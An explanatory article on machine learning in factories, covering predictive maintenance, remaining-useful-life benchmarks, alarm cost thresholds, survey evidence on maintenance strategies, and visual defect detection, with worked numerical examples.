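# Industrial AI in manufacturing: how machine learning is used in factories and whether it raises productivity

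## What is industrial AI, and what does productivity mean in a factory?

Industrial AI is machine learning used in physical products, in their design, or in the equipment and processes that make them. Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, not only from instructions a programmer wrote. Industrial AI includes a model that detects a worn bearing from a gearbox's vibration and one that picks the temperature of a furnace, but not a chatbot that drafts e-mails for the sales office. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as recently coined and meant to stress applications that scale up and keep performing in working plants.

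Manufacturers use industrial AI at many stages, from design to shipping. In predictive maintenance, a model uses data on a machine's condition to estimate when it will fail, so that a crew can service it shortly before. Inspection systems sort good parts from bad, often using camera images, and engineers use related models to trace a defect back to the step that caused it. Other models choose process settings such as temperature or pressure. Designers test shapes and materials with surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow physical simulations, and some finished products contain learned models. Robots use machine learning to handle parts that do not always lie in the same place. A newer use is the software agent built on a language model, which can, for example, reschedule production when a machine breaks down.

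### Where the boundaries lie

Manufacturers also use AI for work that insurers and retailers do. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026), researchers at the automation company ABB, distinguish these uses from AI that augments production itself. They include translation tools, office assistants, and procurement and personnel software among the general uses, and argue that companies cannot simply transfer production AI from other industries.

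Some surveys also count AI used away from the shop floor. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a 2021 Census Bureau survey of American factories that they helped design. The survey covered AI use in six functions: production scheduling and monitoring, quality control, environmental and safety compliance, equipment maintenance, logistics, and sales forecasting. A plant that used AI only to forecast sales counted as an AI user, even if nothing on its shop floor had changed. The survey predates the spread of generative AI, so the answers do not cover chatbots.

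Fixed-rule automation falls outside the definition too. *A.I. for Smarter Factories*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that rejects machined shafts when they are too long or too short. An engineer chose the limits, and the program applies them until someone edits them. NIST nevertheless counts such tools as AI. A glossary from NIST (2022) also covers software that can recognise, simulate, predict and optimise operating conditions and material properties, which a hand-written physics program can do. Claims about "AI in factories" may therefore be about quite different software.

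The line between machine learning and conventional statistics is less clear. In statistical process control, a chart tracks a measurement such as a part's diameter and raises an alarm when it drifts outside limits computed from past variation. A regression that forecasts next month's scrap also takes its coefficients from data, so it is hard to say in principle why it is not machine learning. The Census survey separated the two through its wording. It counted a system as AI if the system learns from its surroundings and uses what it has learned to predict, recommend or decide, towards a goal that people have set. It asked separately about predictive analytics, meaning statistical or algorithmic forecasts from past data, and about descriptive statistics such as dashboards. McElheran and colleagues report that in test interviews the wording helped respondents distinguish algorithms that learn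 on their own from regressions and older rule-based programs. Far more plants reported predictive analytics than AI, so a survey that merged the two would find a much higher adoption rate.

### From sensor to decision

Bharat Forge Kilsta, a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden, makes components for heavy vehicles. It heats steel rods in an induction furnace about 25 metres long, then shears and forges them. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, describe how data get from the furnace's sensors to its controls. Pyrometers, which measure temperature from a distance, sit in the gaps between the heating coils. Other sensors record where each rod is, how fast it moves and how much power the coils draw. The readings go to programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that run machines. In normal production, the controllers set the power in the furnace's five zones using a recipe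 for the rod's diameter and material, and operators make small corrections from experience.

That is fixed-rule automation, and it mostly works. But when the line stops, the rods have to wait inside, where rollers move them back and forth. Parts of each rod cool in the gaps, leaving alternating hot and cold bands in the steel.

The machine-learning model works on top of the furnace's existing controllers. A server collects the controllers' readings, up to 200 records a second, and software combines them about once a second into a snapshot of the whole furnace. The model uses the snapshot to calculate a new power for each zone. The system converts these powers into voltages with the formula V_new = V_old × √(P_new / P_old), and another program checks that the results are reasonable before sending them to the controllers. An operator decides whether automatic control is on. The pace is deliberately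 slow because the forge's engineers judged that faster changes would not improve control much and might make the furnace unstable. The learned controller has so far been shown to work only on a digital twin, a simulation that runs on the furnace's production data, and not on steel for sale.

Above the controllers, most large plants have further layers of software. Schindler, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models*, set out the five levels of ISA-95, a common standard for factory systems:

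| Level | What sits there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Business planning software (ERP) | Handles orders and purchasing, over months |
| 3 | Production-tracking software (manufacturing execution system, MES) | Schedules work and follows each order |
| 2 | Supervisory system (SCADA) | Lets operators monitor and steer several processes |
| 1 | Controllers | Run individual machines |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Measure and move the physical process, within seconds or milliseconds |

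Information flows both to and from the factory floor. *The Internet of Things for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes production-tracking software that turns orders from business planning into operator schedules and machine settings. The software also receives sensor data and job status, and may respond by moving a repair earlier or changing a shift.

A model can attach at almost any level, and its output can go to people instead of machines. *Analytics for the Optimization of the Soybean Oil Purification Process* (2026) describes a design in which the analytics receive data from the supervisory system and measurements that staff collect by hand, then pass the results to people who steer the process. These operators can ignore bad advice, but if a model directly sets the voltage that heats steel, a bad value takes effect without that check. When a model acts directly, its timing matters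 as well as its accuracy. Schindler and colleagues note that even slight delays in a control system can damage machines or endanger people.

Plants also differ in how work moves through them. A job shop makes small quantities of many different parts, each taking its own route between general-purpose machines. In batch production, a plant makes a quantity of one product, then cleans or resets the equipment before making another, as many food and drug makers do. In continuous flow, material passes through a fixed sequence of equipment with few stops, as in an oil refinery. McElheran and colleagues treat the choice of production method as nearly fixed once a plant exists, and they control for it when they compare plants. The production method probably affects what a model can learn. A continuous plant yields long records of one process, but often at nearly constant settings, so the records are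 a poor guide to what other settings would do. A job shop may make a part only forty times, which leaves little data about that part.

### How the models learn, and from what

Supervised learning needs examples with known answers. The answer can be a category, such as whether a part is defective, or a number, such as the hours a bearing has left. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of supervised learning at a foundry that casts engine and drivetrain parts for heavy vehicles. The foundry makes sand cores to shape the hollow spaces inside a casting, and a faulty core can spoil the part. The team combined production records, controller logs from two core-making machines, maintenance records and the quality department's list of defects for 571,673 products made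 between January 2020 and May 2023. Each example paired the conditions under which a machine made a core, such as sand temperature and gassing time, with a label of defective or not. One of the team's two algorithms was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their predictions. The team trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest.

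Anomaly detection can work without examples of faults. The model learns the normal pattern, such as a pump's usual vibration, and flags readings that depart from it, so it can catch faults nobody has seen before. However, an alarm does not identify the cause. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that the single label "anomaly" can cover many types of defect. A harmless change, such as a new product on the line, may also trigger an alarm.

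Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. At the Swedish forge, the model for one furnace zone receives the zone's temperatures and present power, and picks one of three actions. The digital twin computes the effect on the rod and returns a reward, which is higher the closer the steel stays to its target temperatures. Training favours actions with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Nobody has to specify the right power in advance, but training has to include trying bad settings. McElheran and colleagues observe that on a live line this exploration loses output that the old settings would have produced. A simulation avoids that loss, provided it matches the real furnace.

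Factory data are often less useful than their volume suggests. Owners maintain machines to prevent breakdowns, so *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) calls failures "rare by design". Faulty examples can make up less than 1% of an industrial data set. If one part in 200 is faulty, a model that calls every part good is right 99.5% of the time but finds no faults. Rajasekaran and colleagues discarded good cores until they had equal numbers of good and defective ones. This helps training, but their accuracy figures then describe a half-defective mix that no working foundry produces. Labelling the data also costs money, since some tests need skilled staff and some destroy the part.

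Load, speed, tool wear and the surroundings also change the readings of a healthy machine. Tan and Hoffmann explain that two machines of the same type can differ because engineers adapt each one to its purpose. Lee and colleagues report that models trained on one machine or factory often do poorly on another. They also note that old equipment can have outdated interfaces and licence terms that restrict which sensors a plant can add. At the foundry, the production-tracking software did not clearly show how the cores in a finished casting related to one another, and the team needed several attempts to trace each defect back to a core.

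Since people designed these machines, engineers could in principle use physics to calculate how the machines behave. Tan and Hoffmann give practical reasons why engineers often do not: a detailed physical model of every machine costs too much, whole production systems are too complex to simulate in real time, and companies overhaul plants every few years without updating the engineering data.

### Measuring productivity

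Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and a model can work well without raising it. Output is usually measured as value added, which is the value of what a plant ships minus the cost of the materials, energy and services it buys. A hypothetical plant with 100 workers ships goods worth $40 million a year and buys $25 million of inputs, so its value added is $15 million, or $150,000 per worker. If detecting defects earlier lets the plant ship the same goods with $300,000 less steel, value added rises to $15.3 million and labour productivity rises by 2%, even though nobody works faster.

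Profit differs from value added because it also subtracts wages and benefits, so a pay rise lowers profit but doesn't change value added. A plant that charges more for the same goods looks more productive unless statisticians correct for the price change.

Labour productivity can also rise simply because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs together, including capital. A standard version starts from the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is value added, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α gives the response of output to capital: 1% more capital yields about α% more output. Economists often set it near one third, roughly capital's share of income. Taking logarithms and solving for A gives

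ln A = ln Y − α ln K − (1−α) ln L

or, per worker,

ln(Y/L) = ln A + α ln(K/L).

Suppose the invented plant buys robots and cameras that raise its capital per worker by 12%, while TFP (A) stays the same and α is 1/3. Output per worker then grows by about 4% (1.12^(1/3) ≈ 1.038), from $150,000 to roughly $155,800. If output per worker had instead risen by 6%, TFP would have grown by about 2%.

TFP is a remainder, so any mistake in measuring the inputs ends up in it. McElheran and colleagues move from labour productivity to TFP by adding capital to their regressions. This matters because plants that use more AI also tend to invest more in other equipment, and many data sets lack figures for capital or measure it badly. If new robots are missing from the data, the output they add will look like a gain from AI. Measurement error can also hide gains from AI, since a plant that adopts it may spend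 months of staff time collecting data and reorganising work before output rises. This is one possible source of the dip and later rise known as the productivity J-curve.

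## Can machine learning predict machine failures, and does maintenance based on it pay?

When a machine breaks down, the factory loses output but still pays its workers, so preventing breakdowns is a fairly direct way for industrial AI to raise labour productivity. *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020) distinguishes three maintenance strategies by what prompts the work. Reactive maintenance takes place once the machine has stopped or its products no longer meet their targets. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule, such as fitting a new bearing every 5,000 running hours. Predictive maintenance is prompted by a forecast based on readings such as temperature, noise or vibration.

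Running a bearing until it fails uses up its whole life, but the failure may come during an urgent order and damage the shaft. Replacing parts on a fixed schedule avoids many such failures but discards parts that had months left. Thomas (2018), in *The Costs and Benefits of Advanced Maintenance in Manufacturing*, cites an estimate that up to half of preventive maintenance in manufacturing is unnecessary. Predictive maintenance could reduce both unexpected failures and early replacements, but it adds the cost of sensors, software and wrong forecasts. Reactive maintenance, which means waiting for a part to fail, still makes sense for a cheap fan that a technician can swap in ten minutes. Thomas reports estimates from the early 1990s that put its ideal share at 30% to 40% of all maintenance time.

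### From a vibration to a work order

Suppose the bearing in an electric motor is starting to wear. An accelerometer on the housing measures vibration thousands of times a second, which is far too much data for a maintenance planner to read and more than most models need. Software therefore cuts the recording into short windows and reduces each to a few numbers, called features. One common feature is the root mean square of the n readings in a window, √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n), which rises as the vibration gets stronger.

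Other features indicate particular kinds of damage. If the bearing's fixed outer ring has a pit, every ball strikes it as it passes. In a simple bearing with N balls of diameter d, whose centres travel round a circle of diameter D, the balls strike the pit (N/2) × f × (1 − d/D) times a second, where f is the shaft's speed in turns per second. With nine balls, a d/D of 0.2 and 30 turns a second, that is 108 strikes a second, so a peak in the vibration at 108 hertz points to the outer ring. Temperature needs less processing, but engineers usually have to correct it for load and for the temperature of the air around the motor, so that they don't mistake the effect of a hot afternoon for a fault.

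The next step turns the features into an anomaly score. The simplest score is z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the new value of a feature and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation while the motor was healthy. Learned models can combine many features and account for the motor's speed and load. Either way, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) reports tests of a failure predictor for naval systems at thresholds from 1.5 to 10.5. Thresholds between 7.5 and 9 caught faults with few false alarms, but the results were quite sensitive to the choice. The paper recommends setting the threshold from failure-free runs, which is practical because plants have plenty of them.

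An anomaly score shows that something has changed, but not how long the bearing will last. Another model uses the recent history of the features to estimate the remaining useful life (RUL), the running time or number of cycles left before failure. Suppose it estimates 12 days, a replacement bearing takes five days to arrive and the line has a planned stop in eight days. The planner can then order the part and schedule the replacement for that stop. But if the estimate could easily be wrong by ten days, the bearing might fail before the part arrives.

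The last step is a work order naming the machine, the job and the date. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises manufacturers to check a model's recommendations against operating constraints and keep people in charge of critical decisions. Some developers now give part of this work to language-model agents. One prototype, described in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), raised one false alarm in 20 tests.

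### Training and scoring on simulated engines

Researchers often test RUL models on C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet-engine records from NASA. *FedCMAPSS* (Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. Each record follows one engine cycle by cycle, with 21 sensor measurements and three operating settings. The engine starts in working order, with an unknown amount of initial wear, and then develops a fault that grows. Training records run until the engine fails. Test records stop at a random earlier point, and the model has to estimate how many cycles were left before failure. The simplest of the four subsets, FD001, has one operating condition and one type of fault, while FD004 has six conditions and two types.

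During training, the model receives a window of recent readings together with the correct answer. For an engine that fails at cycle T, the answer at cycle t would be T − t. Most researchers cap it:

RUL label = min(T − t, 125)

If an engine fails at cycle 200, its label therefore stays at 125 until cycle 75 and then falls by one each cycle. An engine with 250 cycles left gives nearly the same sensor readings as one with 150 left, so without the cap the model would have to learn differences that barely show in the data. Cheng and Miao (2026) explain in *CruiseBench* that the cap focuses training on late life, when the damage is clearer. It also makes the test easier, because the correct answer is 125 for every engine in early life.

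Researchers then score the predictions in two ways. The root mean square error (RMSE) gives a typical error in cycles and treats early and late predictions alike. The NASA score does not. If d is the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, each prediction adds

e^(d/10) − 1 when d is zero or more, and e^(−d/13) − 1 when d is negative.

A positive d means that the engine will fail sooner than predicted, so maintenance planned from the estimate may come too late. Lower scores are better. An estimate 20 cycles late adds about 6.4 to the score, and one 20 cycles early adds about 3.7. Because the penalty grows exponentially, an estimate 50 cycles late adds about 147, or 23 times as much as one 20 cycles late. Sorrenti and colleagues found the score so sensitive to a few bad predictions that they considered its average meaningless for some of their tests. The constants 10 and 13 are a convention, so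 no plant should expect them to match its own costs.

### What the 2026 results show

Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, compared five types of model on C-MAPSS and on daily self-monitoring data from 2,444 real hard drives in the data centres of the storage company Backblaze. The hard-drive data came from the first three quarters of 2024, and the study capped the drives' RUL at 60 days.

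| Measure | Simulated engines | Real hard drives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in RUL that the models explained (R²) | about 0.89 | 0.34 at best |
| Predictions within 20% of the true RUL | 59% to 76% | 22% to 24% |

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a model that always guesses the average would score 0. The models therefore predicted the simulated failures well and the real ones poorly. More complex models did not do better. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had the highest R² on three of the four engine subsets. The transformer, the design behind language models, never ranked above fourth of five, although limited tuning may have hurt its results.

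The hard-drive test was also easier than a plant's task in one important way. Hakyemez and Gökhan kept only drives that had failed, so the models never had to distinguish a failing drive from one that would run for years. But some factory machines may wear more gradually than hard drives and give clearer warnings. The drop in accuracy shows that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results on real equipment, but it does not show how large the drop would be on a press or a pump.

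Hakyemez and Gökhan also studied timeliness. They tuned some models for R² alone, some for the NASA score alone and some for both. On the simulated engines, tuning for both hardly changed the accuracy, but it cut the average gap between the shares of early and late predictions from about 9 percentage points to 6. They argue that this would mean fewer unexpected breakdowns, which is possible, but they did not test it. An even split may also be the wrong goal. If a late estimate costs ten times as much as an early one, a plant should want most of its errors to be early. Worryingly, Sorrenti and colleagues' models tended to overestimate RUL slightly just before failure.

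A newer NASA data set, N-CMAPSS, is more realistic than C-MAPSS. It uses recorded flight profiles to simulate whole flights, with climb, cruise and descent, whereas C-MAPSS has one snapshot of the sensors per cycle. Cheng and Miao tested four models on the cruise stage, and the best had an average RMSE of 3.5 cycles. Hakyemez and Gökhan typically got 13 to 15 cycles on C-MAPSS, but they capped RUL at 125 cycles while Cheng and Miao capped it at 28 to 43, so the error is roughly a tenth of the cap in both studies. Cheng and Miao also recorded each run's lowest error on the test data. This understates the error a plant would get, because a plant cannot choose the best version of a model by looking at failures that have not happened yet.

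Small choices can even change which model is most accurate. On cruise data, Cheng and Miao's best model had an error of 3.46 cycles, compared with 3.89 for the runner-up. On whole flights, the runner-up did slightly better, with an error of 2.95 cycles compared with 3.00. They conclude that published N-CMAPSS results cannot be combined into a single ranking because they use different caps, sensors and sampling rates.

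### Why a plant is harder than a simulation

A simulator can run a hundred engines until they fail, but plants record few failures, and many of their records end before the part fails. If a crew replaces a working bearing after eight months, the record shows only that the bearing could last at least that long. Machines in a plant also decline less smoothly than the simulated engines used to train a model, because repairs and new products interrupt the decline.

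Sorrenti and colleagues show how much worse predictions get when failure records are scarce. They divided FD001 among 85 imaginary sites, each with the record of one engine. Models trained at one site had typical errors of 37 to 42 cycles. Hakyemez and Gökhan's figures for FD001 imply that always guessing the average would give an error of about 40 cycles, so these models had learned almost nothing useful. Federated learning, in which sites train a shared model without exchanging their raw data, reduced the error to 27 cycles in the best case, still about twice what models achieve with all the records in one place.

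Another approach is to learn from incomplete records. Each cycle a machine completes leaves it with one fewer before failure, so the current estimate of its remaining life should be one cycle more than the estimate after the next cycle. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, train a model to satisfy this rule, which lets it learn from fragments that end before the failure. Some records still have to reach a failure, because the model needs examples where the remaining life is zero. In their own simulation, with complete records, the average error was 6.2% of a unit's monitored life, against 7.2% for ordinary training of the same network. The method also did better when most of the records were fragments. All of these tests used simulated machines, so they don't show whether the method would work on a plant's maintenance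 history.

Companies seldom release data from real plants. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026), for example, uses proprietary sensor and maintenance records from several industrial sites, so other researchers cannot rerun the test or compare their own models on the same failures.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Maintenance based on even an accurate model can lose money, because failures are rare and there are many chances for a false alarm on healthy machines. Suppose a plant runs 20 machines for 50 weeks, or 1,000 machine-weeks. Without intervention, ten of those machine-weeks would end in a failure, each costing $20,000. An intervention costs $2,000, whether or not the machine needed it, and always prevents a coming failure. The model catches 80% of failures.

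| | Wait for failures | 5% false-alarm rate | 8% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that still happen | 10 ($200,000) | 2 ($40,000) | 2 ($40,000) |
| Justified interventions | 0 | 8 ($16,000) | 8 ($16,000) |
| False alarms among 990 healthy weeks | 0 | 49.5 ($99,000) | 79.2 ($158,400) |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $155,000 | $214,400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | – | 14% | 9% |

The model saves $45,000 at a 5% false-alarm rate, even though six out of seven alarms are false. At an 8% rate, it catches the same failures but costs the plant more than it saves. It breaks even at 72 false alarms, a rate of about 7.3%.

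A simple rule lies behind these numbers. Let p be the probability that a machine will fail this week, given its readings. Waiting costs p × $20,000 on average, and intervening costs $2,000. Intervening is cheaper when

p × 20,000 > 2,000, or p > 10%.

In general, the threshold is the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of a failure. It applies to each alarm, not only to the average. At the 5% rate, 14% of alarms are real, but some alarms may come from machines with only a 3% chance of failing, and ignoring those would save more money. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that failures should occur in about one in ten of the weeks to which the model gives a 10% chance of failure.

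The threshold depends heavily on these costs. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a missed failure on a computer-controlled machine tool costs $25,000 and a false alarm costs $500. If responding to a correct alarm also costs $500, the threshold is only 2%, so the plant should accept up to 49 false alarms for each correct one. The study puts the usual ratio of these costs between 20 to 1 and 100 to 1, which implies thresholds from 5% down to 1%. If repairs prevent only half of the failures they target, the threshold doubles. A failure also costs more if the rest of the line has to wait for the machine.

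Benchmark results often hide the problem of rare failures. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) describes a model that raises an alarm when it estimates that an engine in FD001 has 30 cycles or fewer left. It missed one of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised three false alarms among the other 75, so 24 of its 27 alarms (89%) were correct. But a quarter of these engines were close to failure, compared with 1% of the machine-weeks in the hypothetical plant. There, the same error rates would produce about 10 real alarms and 40 false ones. The model would still save money at the plant's costs, but technicians would find nothing wrong after four out of five alarms and might start to ignore them.

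The worked example also compares the model with doing nothing until a machine breaks, which few plants do for their important machines. If 20 scheduled services at $2,000 each prevented seven of the ten failures, the services would cost $40,000 and the remaining three failures $60,000. The total of $100,000 is $55,000 less than the cost with the model at a 5% false-alarm rate. Anyone claiming that predictive maintenance pays should therefore state what kind of maintenance it replaced.

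### What manufacturers report

NIST's survey of American manufacturers compares maintenance strategies. Thomas and Weiss received 85 responses from maintenance managers and used 71. The respondents' plants made discrete products such as machinery, electronics and vehicles, and no food, textile or chemical plants took part. In their 2020 report, they scaled up the answers and estimated that these industries spent $57.3 billion on machinery maintenance and had $119.1 billion in preventable losses, both in 2016 dollars. Because there were so few responses, the 90% confidence interval for the losses runs from $44 billion to $197 billion. Lost sales make up $100.2 billion of the estimated losses, and some of those sales probably went to other American plants.

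In a follow-up article, *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, Thomas and Weiss split the respondents in half by how much they relied on reactive maintenance. They then divided the less reactive half into plants that leaned towards preventive maintenance and those that leaned towards predictive maintenance. The table gives the average for each group.

| | More reactive half | Less reactive half | Of these, leaning preventive | Of these, leaning predictive |
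|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance spending, % of shipments | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Downtime, % of planned production time | 10.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Defect rate, % | 2.03 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Sales lost to maintenance delays, % | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The less reactive half had 52.7% less unplanned downtime and 78.5% fewer defects. It spent more on maintenance, by 1.3% of shipments, but lost far less production time and fewer sales, so the extra spending looks worthwhile. The case for predictive over preventive maintenance is weaker. Plants that leaned towards predictive maintenance had 18.5% less downtime and 87.3% fewer defects, but these differences amounted to only one percentage point of production time and 0.7 points in the defect rate. These plants spent about three times as much on maintenance, a difference of 2.9% of shipments, and lost more sales to delays. If these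 averages measured the effect of changing strategy, many plants would do better to stay with preventive maintenance.

These comparisons probably do not measure the effect of maintenance. Thomas and Weiss call them "anecdotal evidence" because the groups are small, and the two smaller groups can have had only about 18 plants each. When they recalculated the averages from random portions of the sample, average downtime ranged from 2.0% to 8.3% in the preventive group and from 1.4% to 7.0% in the predictive group, so the ranges largely overlap. The plants also differed in other ways. Thomas and Weiss suggest that companies may adopt predictive maintenance because their customers are especially sensitive to delays and defects, which would explain the lost sales. Well-managed plants may have better maintenance and also, for other reasons, fewer defects. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since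 a crew that spends every day on breakdowns has no time for planned work.

The survey also doesn't test machine learning, because its definition of predictive maintenance covers any work that follows from monitoring a machine's condition. A technician who measures a bearing's temperature every Monday and replaces the bearing when it runs hot would count, even without a model. The survey can therefore suggest that monitoring is useful, but not that a learned model adds anything to a thermometer and a fixed limit.

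Earlier literature made much larger claims. The publications that Thomas reviewed reported cuts in maintenance costs of 15% to 98%. This range comes from a 1988 book and a 2008 review of total productive maintenance, a company-wide programme that aims for zero breakdowns and zero defects. Predictive techniques are usually only one part of the programme. In one case study, a plant spent $1.35 million on consultants and training, and its revenue rose by $17.2 million in two years. The plant had also changed its procedures for switching between products, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from maintenance. Thomas concludes that much of the economic evidence consists of case studies and anecdotes, and that advanced maintenance does not pay in every case.

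Field reports from 2025 do involve machine learning, but they still have this problem. *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (2025) describes a mill that had been losing about 30 hours of production a month to roughly 60 jams. A system using cameras and process signals now warns operators about vibration and misaligned parts. It detected 92.5% of vibration anomalies and 90.7% of misalignments, and the reported saving is 11.5 million rupees a month. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 2.8% but doesn't specify what that is a percentage of. The mill's server processes 42 images a second, so false alarms on 2.8% of images would mean more than one a second, whereas 2.8% of all alarms being false would be an excellent result.

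*IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports that average downtime on its test machines fell from 14 hours a month to five as the system came into use. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the system caused the fall, because companies tend to install such systems after a bad spell, when downtime often improves anyway. Engineers also watch machines with new sensors more closely and may fix problems that the model never flagged.

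Figures for avoided costs are even harder to check. The trade magazine Plant Services reports that the manufacturer Fiberon avoided $274,000 in costs and 178 hours of downtime during an AI pilot. Whoever calculates such a figure has to judge which machines would have failed without the alarms, and nobody can check that once a crew has replaced the part. A plant could estimate the savings better by sending alarms for a random half of its similar machines, keeping the old schedule for the rest, and comparing total costs after a year.

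## How does machine learning find defects and trace their causes?

Inspection keeps faulty parts from reaching customers and saves the cost of working on them further, but the plant has already paid for the material, machine time and labour in them. To ship more good parts, a plant has to stop scrapping sound ones by mistake or remove the cause of the faults. Manufacturers use machine learning for both. Some models examine images of parts, and others search production records for the step that caused the faults.

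### Learning from defects, or only from good parts

The most direct way to teach a model to find defects is to train it on many labelled examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that used this approach in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*. The organisers supplied 1,492 microscope images of semiconductor wafers, the thin slices of silicon from which chips are cut. In the 1,173 images that contained defects, they outlined each defect and labelled it as one of seven types, such as a scratch, stain or bubble. A classifier trained on such images can identify the type of defect, which helps a plant decide what to do with the part. In another track, entrants also had to grade severity, because many small blemishes are acceptable.

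The drawback is the shortage of labelled defects. The winning team had so few real images of dents and damage that it generated 387 artificial ones. A classifier also recognises only the types of defect in its training data, so it may pass an item with a new kind of defect as good.

Anomaly detectors avoid both problems because they train only on good parts. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares new parts with good ones. A large vision network, already trained on other images, turns each small square of a picture into a list of numbers describing how the square looks. The system stores a varied selection of these lists from good parts in a memory bank. When a new part arrives, the system measures how far the list for each square is from the closest list in the bank. These distances form a heatmap, on which a dent should stand out.

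INP-Former, another anomaly detector, extracts a few typical patterns from the image itself and uses them to rebuild the image's features (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026, *Reproducing INP-Former*). A scratch does not fit these patterns, so the model rebuilds it badly, and the size of the mismatch is the anomaly score.

Roming and colleagues' system still often missed very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing pieces, such as the contents of an empty vial. Missing pieces are probably hard to detect because each small square of an image of an empty vial can look like ordinary glass.

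Some teams in the wafer competition combined the two approaches. One used an anomaly detector to set aside the clean images and sent the rest to a classifier. Another fed an anomaly heatmap into its classifier. Both got perfect scores for screening, which measured how well a system caught defective images while passing clean ones. Screening was the hardest part of the competition for most teams because the test images had different lighting, wafer textures and defect sizes from the training images. Eight of the nine teams outside the top five scored below 0.56 out of 1. The team that outlined defects most accurately had the lowest screening score, 0.255. Sun and colleagues conclude that false alarms under changed conditions are the main bottleneck.

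### Choosing a threshold

Inspection models usually produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores mean "reject". As with maintenance alarms, the best threshold depends on what a missed fault and a false alarm cost. A plant with a stock of known defects can test thresholds on them. Without any defects, it can only set the threshold from good parts. Roming and colleagues hold back an eighth of their images of good parts and set the threshold 30% to 50% above the level that 95% of the anomaly values stay below. This limits false alarms but does not show how many defects will get through. On one piece of sheet metal, their model detected a scratch, but the threshold removed part of it from the result.

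A threshold can also become outdated if a lamp dims, a supplier delivers shinier metal or the product changes, because good parts may start to look unusual. The specification can also change while the parts stay the same. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) simulates this by adding artificial blemishes to images and counting them as normal until a stricter specification makes them defects. The researchers then have to remove the blemished images from the training data, because a detector trained to treat a blemish as normal will keep accepting it.

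### Benchmark scores and real parts

Researchers often compare anomaly detectors by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect model gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained and tested INP-Former on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Contents | AUROC for whole images |
|---|---|---|
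| MVTec AD | 15 categories of products and textures | 99.7% |
| VisA | 12 categories of complex objects | 98.9% |
| MVTec AD 2 | 8 categories, including shiny and transparent objects, under at least four kinds of lighting | 63.4% |

INP-Former is close to perfect on the older benchmarks and not far above guessing on the newest. Liang and Osorio Rivera used the default settings and shrank the images, which can blur fine defects. This may partly explain the low score, since the strongest entries in a 2025 competition on MVTec AD 2 were largely based on INP-Former. Still, the result shows that a nearly perfect score on MVTec AD is a poor guide to how well a method finds defects in harder parts.

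A high AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for rejecting a part, because it measures only how well the model ranks images. *Balanced accuracy* depends on the chosen threshold and is the average of the share of good parts passed and the share of defective parts caught. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), four classifiers trained on both good and defective images from MVTec AD had balanced accuracies of 87% to 94%.

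Roming and colleagues tested how accurately their system marks the pixels of a defect in MVTec AD 2. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the system marks most of the defective pixels and few others. The system averaged 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for the previous year's best entry, but its average fell to 54.4% when the lighting varied. Scores also differed widely between products, with 88% on fabric but 12% on cans, and less than 1% on cans in varied lighting. These scores understate the system's usefulness to a plant that only needs to reject bad parts, because a detector can find every defect without outlining it accurately.

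Changes in lighting affect some methods much more. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes the system that Roming and colleagues built on, reports that a detector called MSFlow lost about half its score for locating defects when the lighting varied.

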